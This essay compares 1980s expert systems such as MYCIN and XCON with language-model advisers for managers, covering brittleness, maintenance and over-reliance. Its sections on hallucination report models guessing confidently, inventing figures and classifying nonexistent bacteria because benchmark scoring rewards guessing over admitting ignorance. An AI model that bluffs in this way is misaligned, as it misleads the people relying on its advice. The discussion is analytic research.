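# What the failures of 1980s expert systems predict for language models that advise managers

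## How expert systems and language-model advisers work

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice by applying if-then rules, which its builders got from specialists and wrote by hand. In the 1980s companies and hospitals used these programs for jobs like diagnosing disease, reading measurements from oil wells and deciding on credit. Many covered only a narrow domain, were expensive to keep current, and gave no warning when a case fell outside their rules.

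A large language model is a program that produces text based on patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing about how text tends to continue. Managers, doctors, lawyers and officials now ask such models for advice. A language-model adviser is a model with its instructions and any documents it can access, used by someone who has to make a decision.

Expert systems and language models work in almost entirely different ways, but both leave their users with a similar problem. Someone facing a high-stakes organisational decision, meaning one that is hard to reverse and would harm the organisation if wrong, gets a recommendation from a machine and has to judge how far to trust it. Which failures of expert systems that person should expect from language models depends a good deal on how each produces its answers.

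### Inside an expert system

*An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, divides an expert system into three parts. The knowledge base holds rules and facts about the domain. The working memory holds the data on the current case and the program's conclusions so far. The inference engine is a general procedure that compares the rules with the working memory and picks which rule to apply next. *Production Systems (OPS-5 family)*, a set of notes on a family of rule languages, compares the rules to long-term memory and the working memory to short-term memory. The main attraction of keeping the rules separate from the engine was that, ideally, the owner could change the advice by adding or deleting a rule without changing the rest of the program.

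Suppose a timber wholesaler sells to small firms on credit, and its credit manager has sat down with a programmer and produced five rules.

- Record rule: if the customer has traded for at least five years and has paid no invoice late in the past year, then its payment record is good.
- Debt rule: if the customer's debts are below 40% of its annual sales, then its debt burden is light.
- Risk rule: if the payment record is good and the debt burden is light, then the risk is low.
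- Approval rule: if the risk is low and the credit requested is below 10% of annual sales, then approve.
- Refusal rule: if the customer has paid three or more invoices late in the past year, then refuse.

A joinery firm asks for $80,000 of credit. It has traded for twelve years, has never paid late, owes $300,000 and sells $1 million of work a year. An engine that runs forwards starts from these data and looks for any rule whose if-part they satisfy. The record rule matches and adds "payment record good" to working memory. Debts are 30% of sales, so the debt rule adds "debt burden light". The risk rule requires both conclusions, so it matches only now and adds "risk low". The request is 8% of sales, so the approval rule matches and the program recommends approval.

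An engine that runs backwards starts from the goal, a decision, and looks for rules that end in one. It finds the approval rule, which requires low risk. Only the risk rule can establish that, and it requires a good payment record, so the engine turns to the record rule. That rule depends on how long the firm has traded, which no rule can establish, so the program asks the clerk. It checks the remaining conditions the same way, asking about late invoices, debts, sales and the sum requested, and reaches the same approval. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics, mostly ran backwards, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project.

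If a firm has traded for two years and never paid late, the record rule fails, so the risk and approval rules fail too. The refusal rule also fails, and the program stops without a recommendation. This doesn't help the clerk much, but the clerk can see that there is no recommendation.

### A case the rules did not foresee

In a variation on the joinery firm example, the firm sells 70% of its output to a single housebuilder, which went bankrupt last Tuesday.

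The program still recommends approval, in the same words it would use for a healthy firm, because its figures are accurate and its rules apply as before. The clerk may well have heard about the bankruptcy but has nowhere to enter it, since none of the five questions concerns the customer's own customers. Many expert systems could explain their output, but an explanation here would list the same four rules, each of them true of the firm. A confidence score wouldn't help either. Builders often attached a number to a rule to show how strongly the specialist believed it. If the credit manager had given the risk rule 0.9 and treated the others as certain, both the healthy firm and the one threatened by the bankruptcy would score 0.9, because the number measures confidence in the rule, not whether the rule was meant for the case.

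Real systems went wrong in a related way. The course text *Knowledge Based Systems* reproduces a MYCIN session about a 55-year-old man with a blood infection, in which the program listed two likely bacteria. The clinician testing it objected that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, should not be on the list and that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS, a companion program for debugging, traced *Pseudomonas* to a rule that applied only when the organism's broader family was unknown, which it was because the knowledge base lacked the rule that would have identified it. The *Pseudomonas* rule carried a weight of only 0.3, but the list on the screen didn't show this weight, and the repair began only because the clinician could already tell that the answer was wrong.

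Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attributed the trouble to how little knowledge lay behind the rules. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and treatments without any model of how a disease causes its symptoms, and similar programs often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge. The wholesaler's rules have the same defect. They link a good record to low risk but don't represent why a firm with a good record might suddenly stop paying.

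### Knowledge engineering

Missing knowledge can be added to an expert system by writing another rule. But knowledge engineering, the work of drawing such knowledge out of specialists and writing it as rules, was slow. *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, describes the routine. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer changes them and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken. If something has, the two of them discuss it and start again. If not, the specialist tries new cases until one goes wrong, and the cycle repeats until a substantial number of cases pass. MYCIN's builders came to regard the time this took as one of the key problems in building an expert system.

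Expert systems were difficult to build partly because specialists could not simply recite what they knew. Feigenbaum (1977), who gave knowledge engineering its name, wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." Textbooks did not fill the gap, since they tend to leave out the messy working detail that practitioners find obvious. Specialists also differed among themselves. The builders of an oil-well program learned late in the project that the expert behind their first rules worked in a very different style from others in the field.

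Rules also interfered with each other. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the existing ones, but they had to abandon that assumption. If someone adds the rule "if the customer's main buyer is bankrupt, then refuse" to the credit example, the joinery firm satisfies both that rule and the approval rule. Somebody then has to decide which rule takes precedence, and has to check every later rule for the same problem.

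The labor needed to build an expert system depended greatly on how narrow its task was. PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests, reached 55 rules with under 50 hours of a lung specialist's time and under 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 fresh cases it agreed with the specialist roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the comparison treated severity. But PUFF reused MYCIN's inference engine, and its inputs were mostly instrument readings. Gevarter estimated that the early systems took 20 to 50 person-years each and that a complex one in 1982 took up to ten, plus a year or two to train each engineer. Four years later, Bobrow and colleagues still estimated tens of worker-years for a large system covering a wide domain.

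Builders responded by choosing their tasks carefully. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two and that are "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare". They warned against tasks that relied heavily on common sense or on understanding people's intentions. Deciding whether to buy a competitor or close a plant meets almost none of these criteria. The 1980s record therefore mostly covers narrow, repetitive work, while people now ask language models the kinds of questions that careful knowledge engineers turned away.

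In 1982 Gevarter guessed that the US government was spending about $10 million a year on expert systems, and he cited a count by Randall Davis of MIT of four that routinely solved difficult problems. Companies bought them anyway. A few showpieces, above all Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which checked and completed computer orders, persuaded managers that the savings were real. *AI becomes an industry (1980–present)* (2020) reports that nearly every major US corporation had an AI group by the end of the decade, and that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That total includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware, so it overstates the market for advisory systems. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection of the trade, the expert-system vendors together "didn't accomplish much", with credit decisions at American Express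 among the exceptions.

### Inside a language-model adviser

Gevarter expected that around the year 2000 programs would begin to build knowledge bases from text with little human help. Language models now learn from text, about two decades later than Gevarter expected, but without producing rules.

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The weights come to reflect the content of the text as well as its grammar. For example, a model trained on thousands of accounts of business failures will treat "its suppliers went unpaid" as a likely continuation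 of one. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on scores for its own answers, until it reliably follows instructions and responds to questions. After that, the weights stay fixed until the developer issues a new version, so the information in them can become out of date.

Software combines the user's question with the organisation's standing instructions, and often with passages from the organisation's own files, into one long text for the model. Finding those passages is called retrieval. Typically the software has already split the files into chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar lists. It then picks the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. The model generates its answer one token at a time, choosing each from its probabilities and adding it to the text before computing the next. Many current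 models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some run searches or calculations along the way.

In the joinery firm's case, the wholesaler instructs this adviser to follow the credit policy and to recommend approval, refusal or referral to the manager. The files contain the firm's accounts and the policy, which is the five rules in ordinary prose. The clerk asks whether to grant $80,000 in credit. Retrieval brings up the right pages, and the model writes a few paragraphs recommending approval, citing the firm's twelve years of trading, the 30% and the 8%.

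If the clerk mentions the bankrupt housebuilder, a current model will very probably recommend referral and explain that a firm about to lose 70% of its sales may not be able to pay, although nobody at the wholesaler wrote a rule for that case. This is an advance on the expert system, which could not even take the fact as input.

If the clerk hasn't heard about the bankruptcy, the adviser will write a fluent, well-argued approval unless it can search the news and does so. The bankruptcy happened after training ended, and the wholesaler's files don't mention it. The adviser may also retrieve last year's policy and apply its 15% limit instead of the current 10%. If the firm's accounts are missing, the model may make up a plausible debt figure, whereas the expert system would have had to ask the clerk. Models guess in such cases because of how training rewards them.

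| Piece of knowledge | Expert system | Language-model adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% limit | The approval rule | The policy document, if retrieval finds it |
| A bankrupt buyer endangers its supplier | Nowhere | The weights |
| This firm's debts | Working memory, from the clerk | The accounts or the clerk's question |
| When to refer a case to the manager | Nowhere | The instructions |

The wholesaler can edit a document or an instruction in minutes, but it usually cannot edit the language model's weights. An instruction makes the behaviour it describes more likely without guaranteeing it. When the expert system explains a recommendation by listing four rules, those are the rules it used to reach it. A language model's stated reasons are more generated text, and they may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

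### The four failures

Brittleness is a sharp drop in the quality of advice when a case falls outside what the system covers. A patient reader could work out roughly where the wholesaler's expert system stops being reliable by reading the if-parts of its rules. Nobody can work out a language model's limits by reading its weights, so finding them requires testing.

Upkeep is the work of keeping an adviser correct as its domain, documents and software change. It fails when it costs more than the advice is worth, or when the organisation stops paying for it but keeps using the adviser. Bobrow and colleagues describe a Xerox prototype for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit. After three months of work, the project paused for another three. During the pause, a simpler disk replaced the old one and the knowledge base became useless.

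Silent failure is wrong advice that gives no sign of being wrong. It often accompanies brittleness, but each can occur without the other. The rules had a gap for the firm with two years of trading, and the blank result made that gap visible, whereas the approval for the joinery firm gave no sign of a problem. Silent failure can also happen on an ordinary case, such as when the system retrieves last year's policy.

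Misplaced reliance is an error by the user, and it can take the form of over-reliance or disuse. Over-reliance is following advice that the user could have recognised as wrong, as when a clerk knows a customer is bankrupt but still follows the adviser's recommendation to approve credit. If the clerk had no way to find out about the bankruptcy, the failure is the adviser's and the clerk isn't over-relying on it. Disuse is ignoring or abandoning an adviser whose advice would have helped. A wholesaler that frightens its clerks out of over-reliance may cause disuse instead.

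One of these failures recurs if language-model advisers harm their users in the same way as expert systems did, for the same underlying reason, on work where the comparison is fair. It has disappeared only if someone has tested current models for it, on the kind of task where expert systems showed it, and found too little to matter. It has changed form if users suffer much the same harm but the cause or the remedy is now different.

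The old upkeep problem, for example, is back if organisations still need specialists to restate their knowledge for the machine every time the business changes. It has changed form if nobody writes rules any more but staff must recheck the adviser whenever the vendor replaces the model. It would have disappeared if the adviser stayed correct with nobody looking after it. For errors in the advice itself, a fair test also needs the error rate of people working alone, since a credit manager with no machine could also have missed the housebuilder's bankruptcy.

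## Theoretical arguments about advisers that can be wrong

The wholesaler's expert system approved credit for a joinery firm whose main customer had just gone bankrupt. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, traced mistakes of this kind to a lack of ordinary knowledge about the world. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend past the scope their designers had in mind and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits. These are two separate problems, and a remedy for one need not work on the other.

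### MYCIN and cholera

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, which matched specialists in bacterial disease when doctors used it as intended. He noted that it could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

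Cholera kills through fluid loss, which continues while the antibiotic works. To recognize this danger, a program has to represent two simultaneous processes and work out which will finish first. The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules had thought about what each treatment would do to a patient, but the program contained only their conclusions. McCarthy noted that it could not answer a question about what might go wrong if a patient took penicillin. He considered it a major unsolved problem to find a convenient way to write down common-sense knowledge about simultaneous events.

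A knowledge engineer could fix this case with a rule that adds fluids for cholera, but McCarthy doubted that rules could fix the general problem. For example, a person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. An if-then rule covers only one of these uses, so the builder has to foresee the others and write a rule for each.

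McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was useless, because a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. When a member of his audience suggested that the patient's safety required common sense in at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient), McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that he found it unclear whether MYCIN needed any. McCarthy's answer relies heavily on the user's knowledge. A doctor knows what cholera does, but a manager often asks an adviser about entering a foreign market because nobody in the firm knows that market, and so may lack the knowledge that would expose a bad answer.

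### Broad knowledge as a cure

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) described expert systems as highly competent within their specialty but prone to fail abruptly outside it. People also do worse outside their expertise, but they are competent over a wider range and decline more gradually because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, draw on experience of the manufacturer's other products, or switch the circuit off and on. A program for diagnosing skin disease has no such general knowledge and might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. Similarly, if someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people will see that it can still mill large parts but that small ones may fall through, while a typical factory-scheduling program cannot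 work that out. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed adding the missing knowledge to the program.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis holds that intelligent performance often requires falling back on general knowledge or drawing analogies from distant fields. They called it a hypothesis and not a principle because they had less evidence for it than for the claim that experts need specialised knowledge. They estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames, each a structured record of one concept, would show a significant gain, and that building it would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. Lenat's Cyc project had already begun. His team was going through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and recording what each writer had assumed the reader knew.

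Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up because they lacked real-world knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a program to learn efficiently by reading only after people had hand-coded a great deal of knowledge. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who hoped for something more elegant.

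Language models are large neural networks that got their broad knowledge from text. A current model should correctly handle the cases of the cholera patient, the spotted car and the drilled plate. So Lenat and Feigenbaum were largely right that expert systems lacked broad knowledge, but wrong that a machine would need a hand-written seed to get it.

Broad knowledge still leaves many problems unsolved for someone making a high-stakes organisational decision. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to write down "consensus reality", the things everybody knows and assumes everybody else knows. But a large loan or an acquisition often depends on something few people know, such as a bankruptcy last Tuesday. Broad knowledge also doesn't guarantee that an adviser will signal when it reaches the limits of what it knows.

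MYCIN had an advantage on that last point, because if a doctor typed the name of a bacterium it had no entry for, it replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy thought this stubborn, since it meant that MYCIN could not cope with the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, but at least the doctor learned that MYCIN did not recognize the bacterium. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 language models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the 11,399 replies classified the nonexistent bacterium anyway. The rate ran from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Some models decline such questions nearly every time, so broad coverage doesn't make bluffing unavoidable. But fluent answers look much the same whether or not the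 model tends to bluff.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of why language models produce falsehoods. It proves that a model that learns to match its training text would produce falsehoods even if that text contained no errors, because producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used as a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice that classifier's error rate.

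The classifier does well on spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, which birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of what a manager wants to know about a particular supplier or a small regional market is also hard to infer from patterns.

This bound applies to a model fresh from the first stage of training, before its developers teach it to answer questions. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge models for its failure to do so. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than abstaining.

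One proposal is for tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

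Access to documents doesn't remove the problem, because the usual grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also leaves out errors that depend on context missing from the question. The fluent approval for the joinery firm is such an error. Everything in the wholesaler's files supported it, so even a model that abstained whenever it should have on the test questions might have written it.

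Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is inevitable in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, whatever the incentives. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarises the 2025 paper of the same name, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining works only if something in the model separates its guesses from its knowledge, and if the model's behaviour depends on that distinction.

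Some such signal does seem to exist. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, closely tracked its error rate. Without instructions about when to abstain, though, the model declined to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence changed little as the penalty for errors rose, and that they kept answering hard questions until their scores went negative. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

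These results fit an explanation based on incentives better than one based on architecture alone, but they don't show how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues named both inability and incentive as causes without separating them by experiment.

The evidence supports the proposed remedy less well than the diagnosis. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested stated penalties on four small open models, each at three stages of its later training. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but it changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be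 correct, the threshold had almost no effect on whether they gave it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models of the kind companies buy: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but when an error lost three or nine points, all four scored lower than a model that never answered. It helped to add a crude check that asks the model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The paper's scores imply that this check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%, so the safer system would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

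If the wholesaler adds "refer the case if you are unsure" to its adviser's instructions, the adviser will probably refer more cases. The wholesaler would still have to check whether the referred cases are the doubtful ones.

### Rules that flag an unfamiliar case

Builders of rule systems tried to supply the missing signal from outside the rules. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) discusses an old and possibly apocryphal story about a program that diagnosed pregnancy in a man because its rules did not state that only women become pregnant. The paper describes a way to flag such cases without giving the program common sense. For each path through the rules, the program recorded the values that had appeared in earlier cases for every item of data, including items that no rule used. When a new case had a value outside that record,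 the program attached a warning to its conclusion.

Suppose the wholesaler's form had a field for the share of a firm's sales that goes to its largest customer, and no firm approved so far had exceeded 40%. The joinery firm's 70% would set off a warning, although none of the five rules uses that field.

Compton and colleagues tested the method on 21,822 sets of thyroid results. They began with an empty knowledge base, and a simulated expert added a rule after each error. The warnings caught 92% of the errors. In a harder version, where the expert corrected only errors that had triggered a warning, the warnings caught 86%, and only 0.4% of all cases got a wrong conclusion with no warning. About 15% of cases drew a needless warning, so only about one warning in seven pointed to a real error. A clerk who sees six false alarms for every real one may well stop reading the warnings.

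Most of the errors that the method missed involved patients with almost normal results. Several of their readings were slightly off, but each was within the range seen before, and only the combination was informative. The method did worse in tic-tac-toe, where a square matters only in relation to the others, and missed 28% of the errors.

Moon tried a comparable outside check on language models, adjusting the model's own estimate that its answer was right, using questions with known answers, and then applying a cut-off. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, a cut-off of 0.75 did worse than simply offering the model "I abstain" as an answer. Such checks depend on new cases resembling old ones. Compton's version at least reacts when they don't, but only within the data it collects, and the form still has no field for the housebuilder's bankruptcy.

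### When fallible advice helps

In the late 1980s, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out what happens when users can't tell which of an aid's recommendations are wrong. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. Knowing that the aid is fallible, the user accepts only half of its recommendations. Rejecting the others takes time, which cuts the user's accuracy on those cases to 40%. Together they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. Accepting more recommendations raises this figure, so this user would do best to accept them all.

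If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the unaided 60% but worse than the 70% that comes from accepting everything. A user who accepts 90% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice reaches 68% even with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, and so does better than either the aid or the user alone. A user can also reach 74% by predicting, correctly 70% of the time, whether they would solve a problem alone, and consulting the aid only when they expect to fail. Lehner and colleagues conclude that without some such ability, weighing the advice is counterproductive, and the user should either routinely accept it or routinely ignore it.

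They defend the assumption that users can't tell good advice from bad by arguing that denying it means claiming that the weaker problem solver can outperform the stronger before even starting on the problem. This is persuasive if both have the same information, but much less so if the user has information that the aid lacks. For example, a clerk who has heard about an applicant's bankruptcy need not be a better credit analyst than the program to see that it was wrong to approve the application.

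Their calculation assumes the aid is equally accurate on all cases, but a brittle adviser's accuracy falls sharply on some of them. The following model allows for this. It is an illustration made for this comparison, not taken from the work above, and its numbers are invented.

The adviser is right with probability a, and the user alone is right with probability h. The user rejects wrong advice with probability d and right advice with probability f, and after a rejection acts on an independent judgement. When the adviser is right, the pair succeeds if the user accepts, or if the user rejects the advice and gets there anyway. When the adviser is wrong, the pair succeeds only if the user rejects the advice and then decides correctly. Adding these up gives:

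accuracy = a(1 − f + fh) + (1 − a)dh

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time alone, rejects 20% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice, and decides alone after rejecting advice, with the same 70% accuracy. On ordinary cases, where the adviser is right 90% of the time, the user with the adviser is right about 90% of the time. On cases outside the adviser's competence, where it is right 30% of the time, the user with the adviser is right only 39% of the time, far below the 70% the user achieves alone. Even if the user rejected 80% of the wrong advice on these cases, accuracy would be 69%, still just below 70%. For the adviser to improve the user's accuracy, it must be right in more than about 66% of cases if the user rejects 20% of wrong advice, or about 33% if the user rejects 80%.

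On the ordinary cases, a user who accepted everything would also be right 90% of the time. Checking gains almost nothing there, so daily experience gives users little reason to keep doing it. If one case in ten lies outside the adviser's competence, a user who catches a fifth of the wrong advice is right 85% of the time overall. The adviser would look successful in an annual review, even though the user was right on only 39% of the cases outside its competence. If the adviser abstained on those cases and left the user to decide alone, accuracy on them would rise to 70%. Overall accuracy would rise only from 85% to 88%, so it is a poor measure of the benefit of abstaining.

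Because it assumes independence, the formula treats the user's own judgement as equally good whether or not the adviser is wrong, and as no worse after reading a wrong recommendation. Cases that the adviser gets wrong may be hard for everyone. If the user alone would get right everything that the adviser gets right, and enough of the rest to make 70% overall, the 69% falls to 62%. But users who are good at spotting bad advice may also be good at finding the right answer. If everyone who would have decided correctly alone also catches the adviser's error, the 69% rises to 79%. The adviser is then worth having, because users alone reach only 70%.

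Lehner and colleagues saw the danger of an aid sharing its user's errors. When they assumed that the aid solved every problem the unaided user could solve, they reported a small loss of accuracy in their example. They therefore suspected that designing aids to imitate human experts was a mistake. Language models learn from what people have written, quite possibly including the textbooks and trade press that the manager asking for advice has read, so they may share some of the manager's errors.

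## Case histories of expert systems in use

Calculations like Lehner's treat an adviser's accuracy as fixed. In a working organisation it drifts as the firm brings out new products and the law changes, so somebody has to keep rewriting the rules. The fullest account of that work concerns XCON, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' orders for computers.

### Orders at Digital

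Digital let its customers pick their own components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 included about 90 components, chosen from some 400. Some orders left out a part that other components needed, and others combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors caught these mistakes by hand and drew the diagrams that technicians used for assembly. Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for the job.

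*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 account of the project, describes how he built a first version, then called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University in about three person-months. He worked from two manuals and conversations with one Digital engineer. This version had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Judging by its mistakes on harder ones, McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only about a third. Five months later the program had 750 rules, and special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

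In the autumn of 1979 six specialists examined the program's plans for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, nearly all at a level of detail that human configurers did not work out. Digital began using the program in January 1980, with a technical editor checking its diagrams, and people there expected it would soon get at least 90% of orders right.

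From May to the end of that year, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes: a wrong description of a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a typing or data error in the order, and a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report. The first three are faults in the program's knowledge, and if each report concerned one problem, they affected roughly 24% of orders. McDermott and a Digital engineer had fixed all 12 mistakes found in the original test of 50 orders, yet the error rate was about the same as in that test. Orders had grown more complex in the meantime, but McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The 50 test orders were far too few to reveal the gaps in its knowledge.

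Digital usually learned within days when its expert system had produced a wrong plan, because an editor looked at each plan and a technician then had to build a machine from it. A manager who takes bad advice about entering a foreign market may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice was to blame.

### Twelve rules a day

McDermott gives the size of the program up to the end of 1980. *R1 And Beyond*, a 1983 talk by Polit, a Digital employee, gives later figures, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last one.

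| Date | Rules | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott demonstrates the prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | The version that Digital tests and puts to work in 1980 |
| June 1980 | 500 | Carnegie Mellon finishes a rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | All of Digital's US assembly plants use the program |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over upkeep |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | The program covers every VAX-11 built in the US |
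| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |

Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100. Over 250 working days, that is about 12 changes a day, or one every 40 minutes, and more if some rules changed twice. If one change in a hundred introduced a fault, the maintainers would have introduced a new fault every eight working days.

Of the about 350 rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The rest gave the program new abilities, such as laying out cabinets on a customer's floor.

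A complaint that shocked McDermott led to one of these abilities. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the program added the missing parts, which he had understood to be a principal reason for building it. But when a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. A diagram that included parts nobody had ordered was no use for that. The program's knowledge of computers was correct, but it lacked knowledge of how the plant worked. Producing a second diagram for such orders took about 50 more rules.

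Engineers at AT&T built a similar program for telephone equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and reports that the rate for some AT&T products was close to that. The engineers also could not control when products changed. If the factory released a product on Monday and the program was not updated until Friday, the program could not produce a valid order all week.

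Before AT&T had its program, its sales staff relied on paper ordering guides, spreadsheets and small PC programs, all copied from the official engineering drawings, and these also frequently went out of date. A good part of the upkeep therefore came from the products and would have been needed without an expert system, but the expert system added the need for someone who could write rules.

Legal expert systems were harder to maintain in one respect. A manufacturer decides when its own catalogue changes, but legislatures amend and repeal law at irregular and unpredictable intervals, as Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) observed in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*. They also observed that the resulting trouble had limited the practical use of legal expert systems.

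### How one change disturbed other rules

Changing one rule can have unintended effects when other rules use its conclusion. Suppose the timber wholesaler adds a sixth rule, which gives 60 days to pay to any customer with a good payment record. A year later a young firm defaults, and the credit manager raises the years of trading required for a good record from five to eight. This tightens credit approvals as the manager intended, but it also withdraws the 60 days from every customer that had qualified with between five and eight years of trading. Some of them will complain to a salesman who doesn't know why their terms changed.

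XCON's rule language, OPS, made rules depend on each other in a less obvious way. If several rules matched at the same step, OPS usually applied the most specific one, and McDermott relied heavily on this. A maintainer who added a narrower rule could therefore stop an old one from applying without editing or even reading it.

Somebody will spot the problem in a set of six rules, but in a set of 6,200 the maintainer has to work out what each neighbouring rule is for. Yen, Juang and MacGregor note in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that the purpose of rules in large systems is usually not well specified.

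In 1981 McDermott reported that XCON had gained two large new abilities "with virtually no change to the rules already there", and he took this as support for the claim that rule-based programs could grow piece by piece. But the program then had 850 rules, and people who had built it did much of the adding. Six years later, Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

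When four people at Carnegie Mellon rewrote the 750 rules of McDermott's expert system in 1980, they needed only 500 to do the same work and a little more. They dropped about 150 rules that duplicated others or handled separately what one general rule could cover, and another 150 that only checked for finished goals or looked things up. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge a piece at a time was probably unavoidable in this kind of work, but that it made the rules hard for a human maintainer to read. He expected to need at least one more rewrite.

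Digital wrote the next version of XCON in a new rule language, RIME. The product range had become too complex for one person to know, so engineers divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise. While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain. Their paper therefore describes the gains Digital hoped for, since confirming them would have taken years of maintaining the system in RIME.

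### The maintainers

Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital planned a group of 12 for its first year in charge of XCON: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to change the rules and three to fit the program into the company's routines. According to McDermott, the five took about three months on average to become proficient in the rule language. Polit describes a harder handover, in which most of the group were engineers with no background in artificial intelligence and needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over.

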